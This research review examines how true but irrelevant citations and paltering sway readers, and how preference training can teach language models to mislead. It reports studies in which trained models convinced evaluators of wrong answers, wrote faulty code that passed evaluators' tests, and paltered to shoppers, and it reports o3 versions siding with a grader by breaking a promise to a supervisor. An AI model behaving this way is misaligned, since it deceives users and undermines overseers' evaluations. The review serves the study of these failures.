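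This low rate makes it hard to explain why random citations earned less trust than valid ones. Both kinds appear as a number in brackets, so only people who checked them could have known the difference. For about 10% of answers to produce the whole drop of 0.27 points, the ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Some of the gap between random and valid citations may therefore be due to chance differences between the 87 people who got one kind and the 110 who got the other.

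Readers can also recognise a random link much more easily than a tangential one. Someone who asks about cold showers can tell from the address alone that a link about mortgages is irrelevant, but a link to a study of cold water and mood would look right. Ding and colleagues did not test tangential citations, but readers probably trust them at least as much as random ones.

Participants also rated answers to political questions about 0.3 points higher. Ding and colleagues suggest that people often framed these questions to fit what they already believed, and so got answers they liked. This would be consistent with flattery increasing trust, but the experiment did not measure whether answers matched the beliefs of the person who asked.

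### Researchers' votes

Scientists seem to respond differently. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. The first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. For every question, the software finds up to 30 relevant excerpts from papers and gives the same excerpts to two models. It also removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points from the answers, because formatting can sway voters. The site has collected 20,832 votes, and an AI judge labelled the citations for 3,000 of them.

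The table compares the coefficients from the two sites.

| Feature of the answer | Public votes on Search Arena | Researchers' votes on SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, combined with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included in the figure above |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

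Researchers tended to vote against answers with bad citations, and they were much less swayed by the number of citations alone. The effects are modest. When two answers are otherwise evenly matched, an answer with one unit more of supporting citations has about a 54% chance of winning, and an answer with one unit more of bad citations has about a 46% chance. Zhao and colleagues counted both irrelevant and contradicting citations as bad, so the researchers may have objected mainly to contradictions, which are a more obvious fault than irrelevance.

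Some separate evidence suggests that researchers notice irrelevance. Zhao and colleagues studied 100 cases in which voters had rejected both answers or had preferred a weaker model to one of the top three. One of the five common faults was that an answer avoided the main point and offered tangential or irrelevant information. This fault concerns the whole answer, so it doesn't show that voters would notice one tangential study in an otherwise good answer.

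Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, along with 169 from another dataset, ResearchQA, in which the voters had PhD-level training. In both datasets the voters had access to the cited sources. The reanalysis separates the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, which it measures as:

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

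Here *p* is each source's share of the answer's citations. If an answer cites ten papers once each, *D* is about 3.3. If it cites one paper nine times and another once, *D* is about 0.5.

Experts on SciArena and ResearchQA preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. On SciArena, an answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation of extra citation diversity relative to the competing answer, and 3.5 points less likely for each standard deviation of extra citations. On ResearchQA, it was 11.7 points more likely to win with greater diversity and 6.5 points less likely with more citations, measured the same way.

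The experts may have preferred fewer citations because they disliked repetition. Five papers cited once each have the same diversity score as five papers cited four times each, so when diversity is held constant, an answer with more citations is often one that cites the same papers repeatedly. This could also explain why Zhao and colleagues, who did not separate the diversity of citations from their number, found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect in votes from the same site.

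ResearchQA voters also penalised answers whose in-text citation numbers did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A careful reader can spot this mismatch without opening the sources. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their results provide little direct evidence about tangential citations.

### Expertise and access to sources

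Researchers may have voted differently from the public because they knew the subject or because they could open the papers. If access to the papers explains the difference, a chatbot could help its users by showing the relevant passage next to each claim. This would help much less if the explanation is expertise, because a user who reads an accurate sentence about rats and noradrenaline still has to know what it implies about creativity.

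The voting studies can't separate the effect of expertise from that of access to sources, because SciArena voters had both. Visitors to Search Arena could presumably follow the links too, which suggests that access alone helps little if people don't use it. In the first neuroscience experiment, experts had no sources to open and were still unimpressed by the irrelevant brain science, which supports the expertise explanation. The sites also differed in that SciArena voters had training, saw plain text, and read answers whose sources were all scientific papers.

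Expertise alone evidently doesn't stop readers from being swayed by the number of citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes ScienceArena, a site unrelated to SciArena, where PhD students and faculty members voted on the work of AI research systems. On literature reviews, these experts consistently preferred answers with more citations, even when the answers barely discussed each paper, and often voted against answers that explained fewer papers in more depth. *OmniScientist* attributes this to a "visual bias", in which a page full of author names and dates looks authoritative. It reports no coefficients and did not check whether the citations supported the claims, so this is weaker evidence than the SciArena analysis. The task may also explain part of the preference, since a literature review should cover many papers and five citations may be too few.

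Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs of answers, without the sources, to four AI judges based on the open models Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the human experts did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. More citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork and 2.1 points with Llama, but made no significant difference with the other two. Zhao and colleagues found that the best AI judge they tested, o3, agreed with the researchers' choices only 65.1% of the time.

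Hou and colleagues then altered the reference lists of some ResearchQA answers without changing the text. Giving papers the wrong year or scrambling the words in their titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title linked to a different paper on the list, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges. For a reader checking a claim, a wrong address is a more serious problem than a wrong year, but a judge that can't open the link is unlikely to detect it.

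A judge without the sources also can't tell whether a summary of a paper is accurate. It could still notice from the text that the cold-shower answer never mentions a study of creativity. None of these tests varied how relevant the cited findings were to the question, so it isn't known whether AI judges would score such an answer lower. This matters beyond evaluation because developers also use votes from people and AI judges to train models.

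### Persuading with more facts

Persuasion experiments measure belief more directly than votes or trust ratings do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The treatment conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

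The researchers randomly gave the models different instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or concentrate on facts and evidence. The instruction to concentrate on facts worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, or 27% more. Some of the psychological techniques, including the appeal to moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

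AI and human fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, and used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. They also made about one more factual claim per conversation, even though the selection rewarded only persuasion.

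The study did not randomise the number of claims itself. Telling a model to use facts may also change its tone or the quality of its reasoning, so the 0.3 points might not be the effect of adding one more fact to the same argument. But every comparison in the study points the same way, and the finding agrees with the votes on Search Arena, which favoured longer answers with more citations.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and report that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. This suggests that people responded more to the amount of apparent evidence than to its quality.

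Hackenburg and colleagues write that models persuade by offering "facts and evidence that appear to support their arguments", but the fact-checkers in their study judged only whether each claim was true, not whether it was relevant. Suppose a model arguing for higher spending on railways correctly states that Britain built the first public steam railway. The fact-checkers would count this as an accurate claim, just as they would a good estimate of the economic benefits. Some of the persuasion may have come from irrelevant facts, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

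The effect may also be larger in conversation than in the short texts used in the psychology experiments. Talking with the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory with accurate claims

A stricter test would let a model use only true statements to argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory, and the participants rated their confidence again. A fact-check of the theories found that 91% were false and 2% were true.

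The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker scored the model's claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change when AI argued against it | Average accuracy of claims for the theory | Share of those claims clearly false |
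|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 65.0 | 26.5% |
| 2. Standard model | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 67.5 | 22.8% |
| 3. Told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85.6 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for a conspiracy theory by about 60%, but barely changed the effect of its arguments against one. This is encouraging for honesty training, because much of the model's power to mislead depended on false or doubtful statements. It also fits the view that true claims are generally easier than false ones to support with true statements.

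But belief still rose by 4.6 points (confidence interval 2.5 to 6.6). In most cases the model used mostly true statements to argue for something false, so some of its arguments must have been misleading or weak. For example, if someone wonders whether the government is spraying chemicals from aircraft, a model could accurately describe MK-Ultra, a programme of secret CIA experiments on people in the 1950s and 1960s. This history shows that agencies have done secret and harmful things, but it is slight evidence at best about the aircraft.

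If we read the ratings as probabilities, an increase of 4.6 points from a start in the fifties multiplies the odds by about 1.2. That increase came over a whole conversation, with about 12 checkable claims relevant to the theory. The reader in the cold-shower calculation, who multiplied the odds by 27 after three studies, looks unusually easy to persuade by comparison. However, conspiracy theories are hard to persuade people of, because most people have heard that they are false. Someone asking about a habit they enjoy has probably heard no arguments against it and may want to believe the answer.

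The remaining effect can't all be attributed to true but irrelevant facts. About 6% of the claims were still clearly false and others were partly inaccurate, and these may have contributed to the effect. There was also no control group that talked with the AI about something else. Earlier studies of this kind found almost no change in such groups, but a small bias would matter more for a shift of 4.6 points than for one of 13.6.

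Costello and colleagues considered relevance when choosing which claims to analyze. The AI fact-checker scored every claim the model made, but they focused on substantive claims about the participant's theory and set aside context and commentary. They did not rate how strong each claim was as evidence, so a decisive fact and a barely related one would get the same score if both were true. Rating the claims from the third experiment for strength as well as accuracy would show whether belief rose most in conversations that relied on weak but accurate evidence.

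People also seemed to like being told that their theory was right. In the first experiment, participants who heard arguments for their theory rated those arguments as stronger than other participants rated arguments against theirs (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). They also said they had learned more and found the AI more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for those theories affirmed their judgement.

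The effects could be reversed. At the end of the first two experiments, participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, their belief ended 5.8 points below where it had started, and in the second, 3.2 points below. If a model had used only true statements, the correction would instead have to explain why they don't support the theory, and these experiments do not show how well that would work.

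## Experiments on training models for approval

If raters reward answers for citing research without checking that it is relevant, preference training could teach a model to cite irrelevant research. Several experiments on parts of this process suggest that training for approval can make models more misleading, sometimes through true statements, but none measured irrelevant citations.

### How a rater's blind spot becomes a habit

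*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains how errors enter the training process. Developers want answers that careful experts with unlimited time would judge correct. In practice, they collect ratings from people who have a few minutes and tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long answers. Even these ratings are too slow and expensive to collect at every step of training, so developers build a *reward model*, a program that learns from a sample of ratings to predict how a rater would score any answer.

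A rater who doesn't check relevance will score the cold-shower answer much like a well-supported one. The reward model then learns to give high scores to answers that mention studies, and training makes the language model mention studies more often, even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. In an idealised version of preference training, the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes:

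$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here π<sub>base</sub> is the probability before training, *r* is the reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. A trait becomes more common exactly when the average weight, *e*<sup>βr</sup>, is higher for answers with the trait than for answers without it.

As an illustration, suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a tangential citation, and raters prefer such an answer to an otherwise equal one 57% of the time, roughly the advantage that irrelevant citations had in the Search Arena votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% preference means odds of about 1.33 to 1. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of a tangential citation by 1.33, raising the share from 20% to 25%. With β at 5, it multiplies the odds by the fifth power of that ratio, about 4.1, and the share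 rises to about 50%, so a slight preference among raters can produce a large change in a model.

Training for approval can only strengthen behavior the model already shows sometimes, so a model that never cited irrelevant studies would not learn to do so, because there would be nothing to reward. Stronger training can reverse the effect of weaker training, because a few answers with extremely high rewards dominate the average.

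The mathematics applies to any trait, but Shapira and colleagues tested it on agreement with users' false beliefs. They found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this bias shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers has a similar effect without any retraining. Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to select the most persuasive replies, and the selected replies contained more factual claims.

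### An assistant that knows what the shopper doesn't

*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether training for approval leads models to mislead with true statements. In its main experiment, a model acts as the assistant in an online shop. The customer sees three products and their prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. Only the assistant can see the products' features.

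The researchers took 1,200 of these scenarios and made three versions of each. In one, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another it lacked the feature, and in the third the product information didn't specify. A cheap product with the right feature would please the customer most, so the assistant had a reason to exaggerate. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

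| What the assistant knew about the cheapest product | Claimed it had the feature, before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b, an older model, changed in a similar way. Most of this behavior is ordinary falsehood that a customer could discover by reading the product page. The increase was largest when the assistant didn't know the answer, which may matter for questions that research hasn't settled, such as whether cold showers affect creativity.

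The training might have confused the models about which products had which features. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief. They then compared beliefs with claims using the *Bullshit Index*:

$$BI = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

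In this formula, μ<sub>1</sub> is the model's average belief when it claims that something is true, μ<sub>0</sub> is its average belief when it claims that something is false, σ<sub>p</sub> is the spread of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are "true". The index is 1 if the model makes the same claims whatever it believes, since μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> are then equal, and near 0 if its claims closely follow its beliefs. A model that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes would also score near 0, because its claims still depend on what it believes to be true.

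Preference training raised the index by 0.285 (confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The models mostly retained the facts, but their claims depended less on them.

The index would not flag the three findings in the cold-shower answer, since a model could believe each one and report it correctly. Researchers could still usefully apply it to the conclusion, by checking whether the model claims that a habit works regardless of how likely it thinks this is. But the index needs a plain yes or no, and phrases such as "fits the science" are neither.

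### Paltering and its cost to shoppers

The experiment also counted paltering and three other kinds of misleading language. *Empty rhetoric* is fluent text with no substance, *weasel words* are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", and *unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence. An AI judge, o3-mini, looked for all four in answers from before and after preference training. The answers came from the shopping scenarios, a broader benchmark called BullshitEval with 2,400 scenarios and 100 assistant roles, and a set of political questions.

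| Category | Increase in shopping test | Increase on BullshitEval | Increase on political questions | Effect on shopper's outcome, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

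Paltering increased more in the shopping test than in the other two. Because the training used shopping conversations, the smaller increases in the other tests are probably a better guide to how far the behavior spreads.

The last two columns are regression estimates of how much worse a shopper's purchase turned out when the answer contained each kind of language. Buying nothing scores 0, buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable one. After training, paltering lowered the score by an estimated 0.89, nearly the difference between buying nothing and buying the wrong product. Paltering and unverified claims had been about equally harmful before training, but afterward paltering was significantly more harmful.

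These estimates don't establish that paltering caused the bad purchases, because the researchers did not assign it at random. An assistant has more reason to palter when the cheapest product is unsuitable, which is also when a shopper is most likely to buy the wrong thing.

In one example that the judge counted as paltering, a customer asks for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly recommends a $302 model. After training, it recommends a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", adding that it has a cord, so the battery can't run out, and no bag, so it is easy to empty. It leaves out that the product information doesn't specify the type of filter.

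The cord and the missing bag are real features that have nothing to do with the filter, so this answer is structured much like a tangential citation. But Liang and colleagues present it as an example of a crucial omission, and most of the paltering they describe hides a product's faults. Their benchmark didn't test whether models cite irrelevant research.

The example closest to health science is an answer from o3-mini, which had instructions to recommend an immunity supplement. The model wrote that the supplement contained "ingredients known for their beneficial properties". Even if that were true, it would not show that the supplement works. The answer did disclose that the product was not fully tested.

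### Who approved, and who judged

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the shopping models on ratings from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of from people. This model played the customer, compared two conversations and chose the one with better service. As training continued, its satisfaction ratings rose while the value of its purchases fell. With Llama-2-7b as the shopping model, the average value fell below zero, so the simulated customer would have done better to buy nothing. Showing the rater how the purchase turned out before asking for a rating largely removed the problem.

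The training also rewarded little except immediate satisfaction, whereas commercial developers usually combine several goals, including accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training for approval can do when little else is rewarded, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial chatbots.

People had great difficulty identifying the four categories. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each answer for each category. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.03 and 0.18, and was 0.11 for paltering. The AI judge matched the majority's verdict on paltering in 70% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the participants agreed.

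A second study showed 300 people the judge's reasoning first, and 92% of their individual verdicts on paltering agreed with it. This is weaker support because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, people may have accepted the explanation they were shown.

Participants in the first study saw only the user's question and the model's answer. Someone who doesn't know that a car's engine misfires can't tell that the assistant left this out, so we would expect participants to disagree about paltering. This disagreement makes the measurements less certain, but it also supports the proposed mechanism, because raters in preference training often lack the same information and so can't penalise the omission.

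### Reasoning, divided loyalties and newer models

When Liang and colleagues told several models to think step by step before giving their final answer, empty rhetoric and paltering became more common, by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Most models used fewer weasel words, and the effect on unverified claims varied. In many scenarios the models had instructions to sell or recommend something, so they may have used the extra reasoning to find better selling points rather than to notice weak arguments.

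Instructing the assistant to serve both the user's and a company's interests had a broader effect, increasing all four kinds of misleading language. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and paltering rose by 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

Neither change to the instructions significantly affected the Bullshit Index, but we can conclude little from this. The index was already 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, so it had almost no room to rise. These tests also used only scenarios with a stated fault and asked the model whether it believed the fault existed. If the model almost always did, its beliefs hardly varied, and that alone could push the index close to 1.

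Adding a left-leaning or right-leaning prefix to political questions also increased paltering, from 0% to 19% for Llama-3.3-70b. This is some evidence that models choose facts to suit a position in the prompt, although the facts were political rather than scientific.

These models all date from 2023 to early 2025, and no one seems to have run a similar training experiment on paltering with current models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a related test on two slightly newer small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, and the researchers trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred.

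Misleading content mostly increased, but from a low level. In sales pitches, the share with misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to as much as 2.60% for Llama. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% for Qwen, but fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53% for Llama. These effects are far smaller than those in the shopping experiment, perhaps because of the instruction to be truthful or a gentler training method.

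El and Zou also checked whether real people agreed with the simulated audience. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou tested for misrepresentation and disinformation by looking for invented or contradictory content, so a pitch full of true but irrelevant facts would have passed.

### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues had people judge the trained models' answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a computer program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model built either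 from ratings of similar arguments or from public votes on chatbot answers.

| Task | Change in evaluators' approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, rewards from public votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
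| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models barely became more accurate. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people much less.

The trained models sometimes supported wrong answers by quoting real fragments of the passage that seemed to favour those answers. This is close to tangential citation, and Wen and colleagues note that it caused trouble even for evaluators who checked the passage. At other times the models invented evidence, which a thorough check would have exposed. The paper doesn't report how often they did either, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the error rates.

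In one example, the model argued that redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read, would leave publishers with more funds. It cited statistics about the billions of dollars that open access would add to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues describe the statistics as fabricated, but even genuine ones would have been irrelevant to publishers' funds. An evaluator accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it.

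However, the models also invented evidence before preference training, and evaluators found some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made the evidence more convincing, which suggests that people notice obvious irrelevance. If so, training for approval should remove crude examples, such as a link about mortgages, and keep those that look related to the question.

The programming results show the same kind of selection. Evaluators typically ran a few simple tests, and the training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest ones. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators tried. Tangential citations similarly pass readers' usual check.

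The question-answering experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it drastically shortened the passages during training. About 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The model could therefore learn almost nothing except how to sound convincing, because it couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

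When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading effect disappeared. When they used Llama 3.1 with the text still cut, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They retested only the version that used public votes and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found that the software had cut about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain a model on those.

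Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted online, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated real raters, who don't have time to check long sources. This is a reasonable description of some raters, but the original paper didn't mention it, and the argument doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that had to answer.

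The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. It may be more informative about questions that nobody can answer yet, such as the one about cold showers and creativity, because neither the model nor the rater has a correct answer to rely on. The corrected experiment gives some reason for optimism about other questions, because the model learned to be accurate once it and the reward model had the necessary information.

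### Models that side with the grader

The mechanism described so far works even if the model has no information about who is rating it, because training strengthens whatever earned approval. But a model might also learn that an automated process, called a *grader*, scores its outputs, and start producing what the grader seems to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

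The researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained the other on documents with the preferences reversed. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code, and the size of the difference shows how much the grader's supposed preferences affect the model's code.

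Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or European law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the training run. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at learning from documents.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could finish its task only by using that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

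This experiment is further from tangential citation than the others because the rewards in this kind of training come mostly from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, rather than from people's approval. The experiment covers a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and reading thousands of invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The o3 versions also hadn't received safety training, although Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI has released, leaned towards the grader too.

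If the result extends to written answers, it would affect how researchers should look for irrelevant citations. A model with a simple habit of citing loosely related studies should do so whether or not anyone is checking, so an audit would find it. A model that follows the grader might cite carefully only when it expects a check on relevance, so it could pass the audit and still give users the cold-shower answer.

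## Misused studies and the limits of fact-checking

People misused real studies long before chatbots did, and professional fact-checkers have dealt with the problem for years. Their work shows how hard it is to correct a claim when its sources are real and accurately quoted.

### Two sides citing the same papers on masks

Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues (2023), in *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, studied how people used science to argue about face masks during the covid-19 pandemic. They collected 5.1 million Twitter posts from reply threads under US governors' accounts between March 2020 and April 2021. Of the 194 links shared more than 100 times, they kept those about whether masks work and merged duplicates, which left 81 web pages, videos and long posts containing 1,496 citations. For comparison, they examined 2,426 citations in 77 highly cited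 scientific papers about masks.

They then mapped which papers tended to appear together. In the scientific literature, the papers formed three groups according to field: the physics of mask materials, the epidemiology of covid-19, and older public health research in hospitals and households. The web pages and posts cited largely the same papers, but there the two main groups were for and against masks. Almost everything in both groups came from academic journals. Many of the anti-mask pages used terms such as "statistical significance" and had formal reference lists, and a reader who checked those lists would have found that the sources existed.

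Both sides cited some of the same papers. The most cited, by Leung and colleagues, tested how well surgical masks block viruses that people breathe out. Pages in favour of masks tended to quote its main finding, that masks could stop people with symptoms from spreading coronaviruses and influenza. Pages against masks quoted a later sentence, which reported that masks reduced the virus in droplets "but not in aerosols". That sentence is also accurate, but it is about influenza and was used in arguments about covid-19.

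Another paper, by Long and colleagues, reviewed trials that compared surgical masks with N95 respirators, which fit more tightly. It found no statistically significant difference in how well they prevented influenza. Three anti-mask websites quoted this result without its context, which made it seem that neither kind works. In GRADE's terms, the comparison doesn't match the question, because readers wanted to know whether a mask is better than no mask. The trials would find little difference whether both kinds worked equally well or neither worked at all, so the result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that masks don't work.

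A third paper, from 2015, suggested that cloth masks might increase hospital workers' risk of respiratory infection. A popular US television programme and a legal brief against mask mandates both quoted it. Its lead author, Raina MacIntyre, published at least ten papers in two years supporting the use of masks against covid-19, including one that offered an explanation for the 2015 result. Experts could use this later work to interpret the study, but someone who found only the study on a journal's website would lack that context. Beers and colleagues suggest that publishers add large, conspicuous notes to papers that people often misuse.

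Criticism of research was also more common on the anti-mask pages, where 9% of citations came with advice to disregard at least part of the cited work, compared with 4% on the other pages and 1.3% in the scientific papers. Language models tend to cite work less critically than people do, so a chatbot that misuses a study may be less likely to attack the opposing evidence.

By the team's measure, people shared approving citations of the anti-mask papers 124,000 times, compared with 76,000 times for the pro-mask papers. People who argue with governors on Twitter are an unusual group, so these figures don't reflect public opinion. The study also didn't measure whether the citations changed anyone's mind.

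### The effect of accurate but misleading headlines

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that effect for posts about covid-19 vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. The researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about the vaccines and measured how the headlines changed their intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of the change was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook users saw in the first three months of 2021, and combined the predictions with each link's view count.

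Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

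The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story with a headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a covid-19 vaccine. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The death was real, and the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain, but most people on social media probably saw only the headline.

One death soon after vaccination is very weak evidence against a vaccine. Suppose ten million people get vaccinated and one in 100,000 of them would have died in the following two weeks anyway. About 100 people would then die within two weeks of vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless, and a newspaper could write an accurate headline about any of them.

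The 46-fold difference is a projection from survey answers, not a count of people who refused a vaccine. Unflagged stories may also be inaccurate, because fact-checkers can't review every story. The difference came almost entirely from the number of views, so the study suggests that misleading truths can do more harm in total than lies if they are much more common, but it doesn't show that they are more persuasive. This may also apply to AI answers, since the audits found far more real sources that failed to support a claim than invented ones.

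### Ratings for misleading claims

Fact-checkers have categories for this kind of error. Climate Feedback, a website where scientists review claims about climate change, has a *claim reviews framework* that includes a fault called "Fails to grasp significance of observation", defined as "Uses an observation in support of a conclusion that it does not support." This is almost a definition of tangential citation. The framework also covers flawed reasoning, in which the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, as well as cherry-picking and missing context.

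Science Feedback, which runs the website, gives its reviewers similar advice. Its *Process* explains that misleading arguments often depend on "hidden and weakly supported assumptions" instead of factual errors. In 2026, its verdicts included "Inaccurate", "Misleading" and "Unsupported". "Unsupported" would suit the cold-shower answer, because the answer's conclusion could still be true.

These verdicts often have milder consequences than "false". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays outside organisations in many countries to rate posts. Its *How fact-checking works* lists six ratings: false, altered, partly false, missing context, satire and true. Meta takes its strongest action against posts rated false or altered. Its *Fact-Checked Misinformation* explains that the company generally labels posts rated "missing context" but doesn't limit how many people see them. Meta has a separate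 approach in the United States.

There are good reasons for this leniency. A newspaper should be able to report an unexplained death, and a company could easily suppress legitimate debate if it hid accurate posts because of what readers might conclude from them. But the policy also lets people spread a misleading message more widely if they use only true statements.

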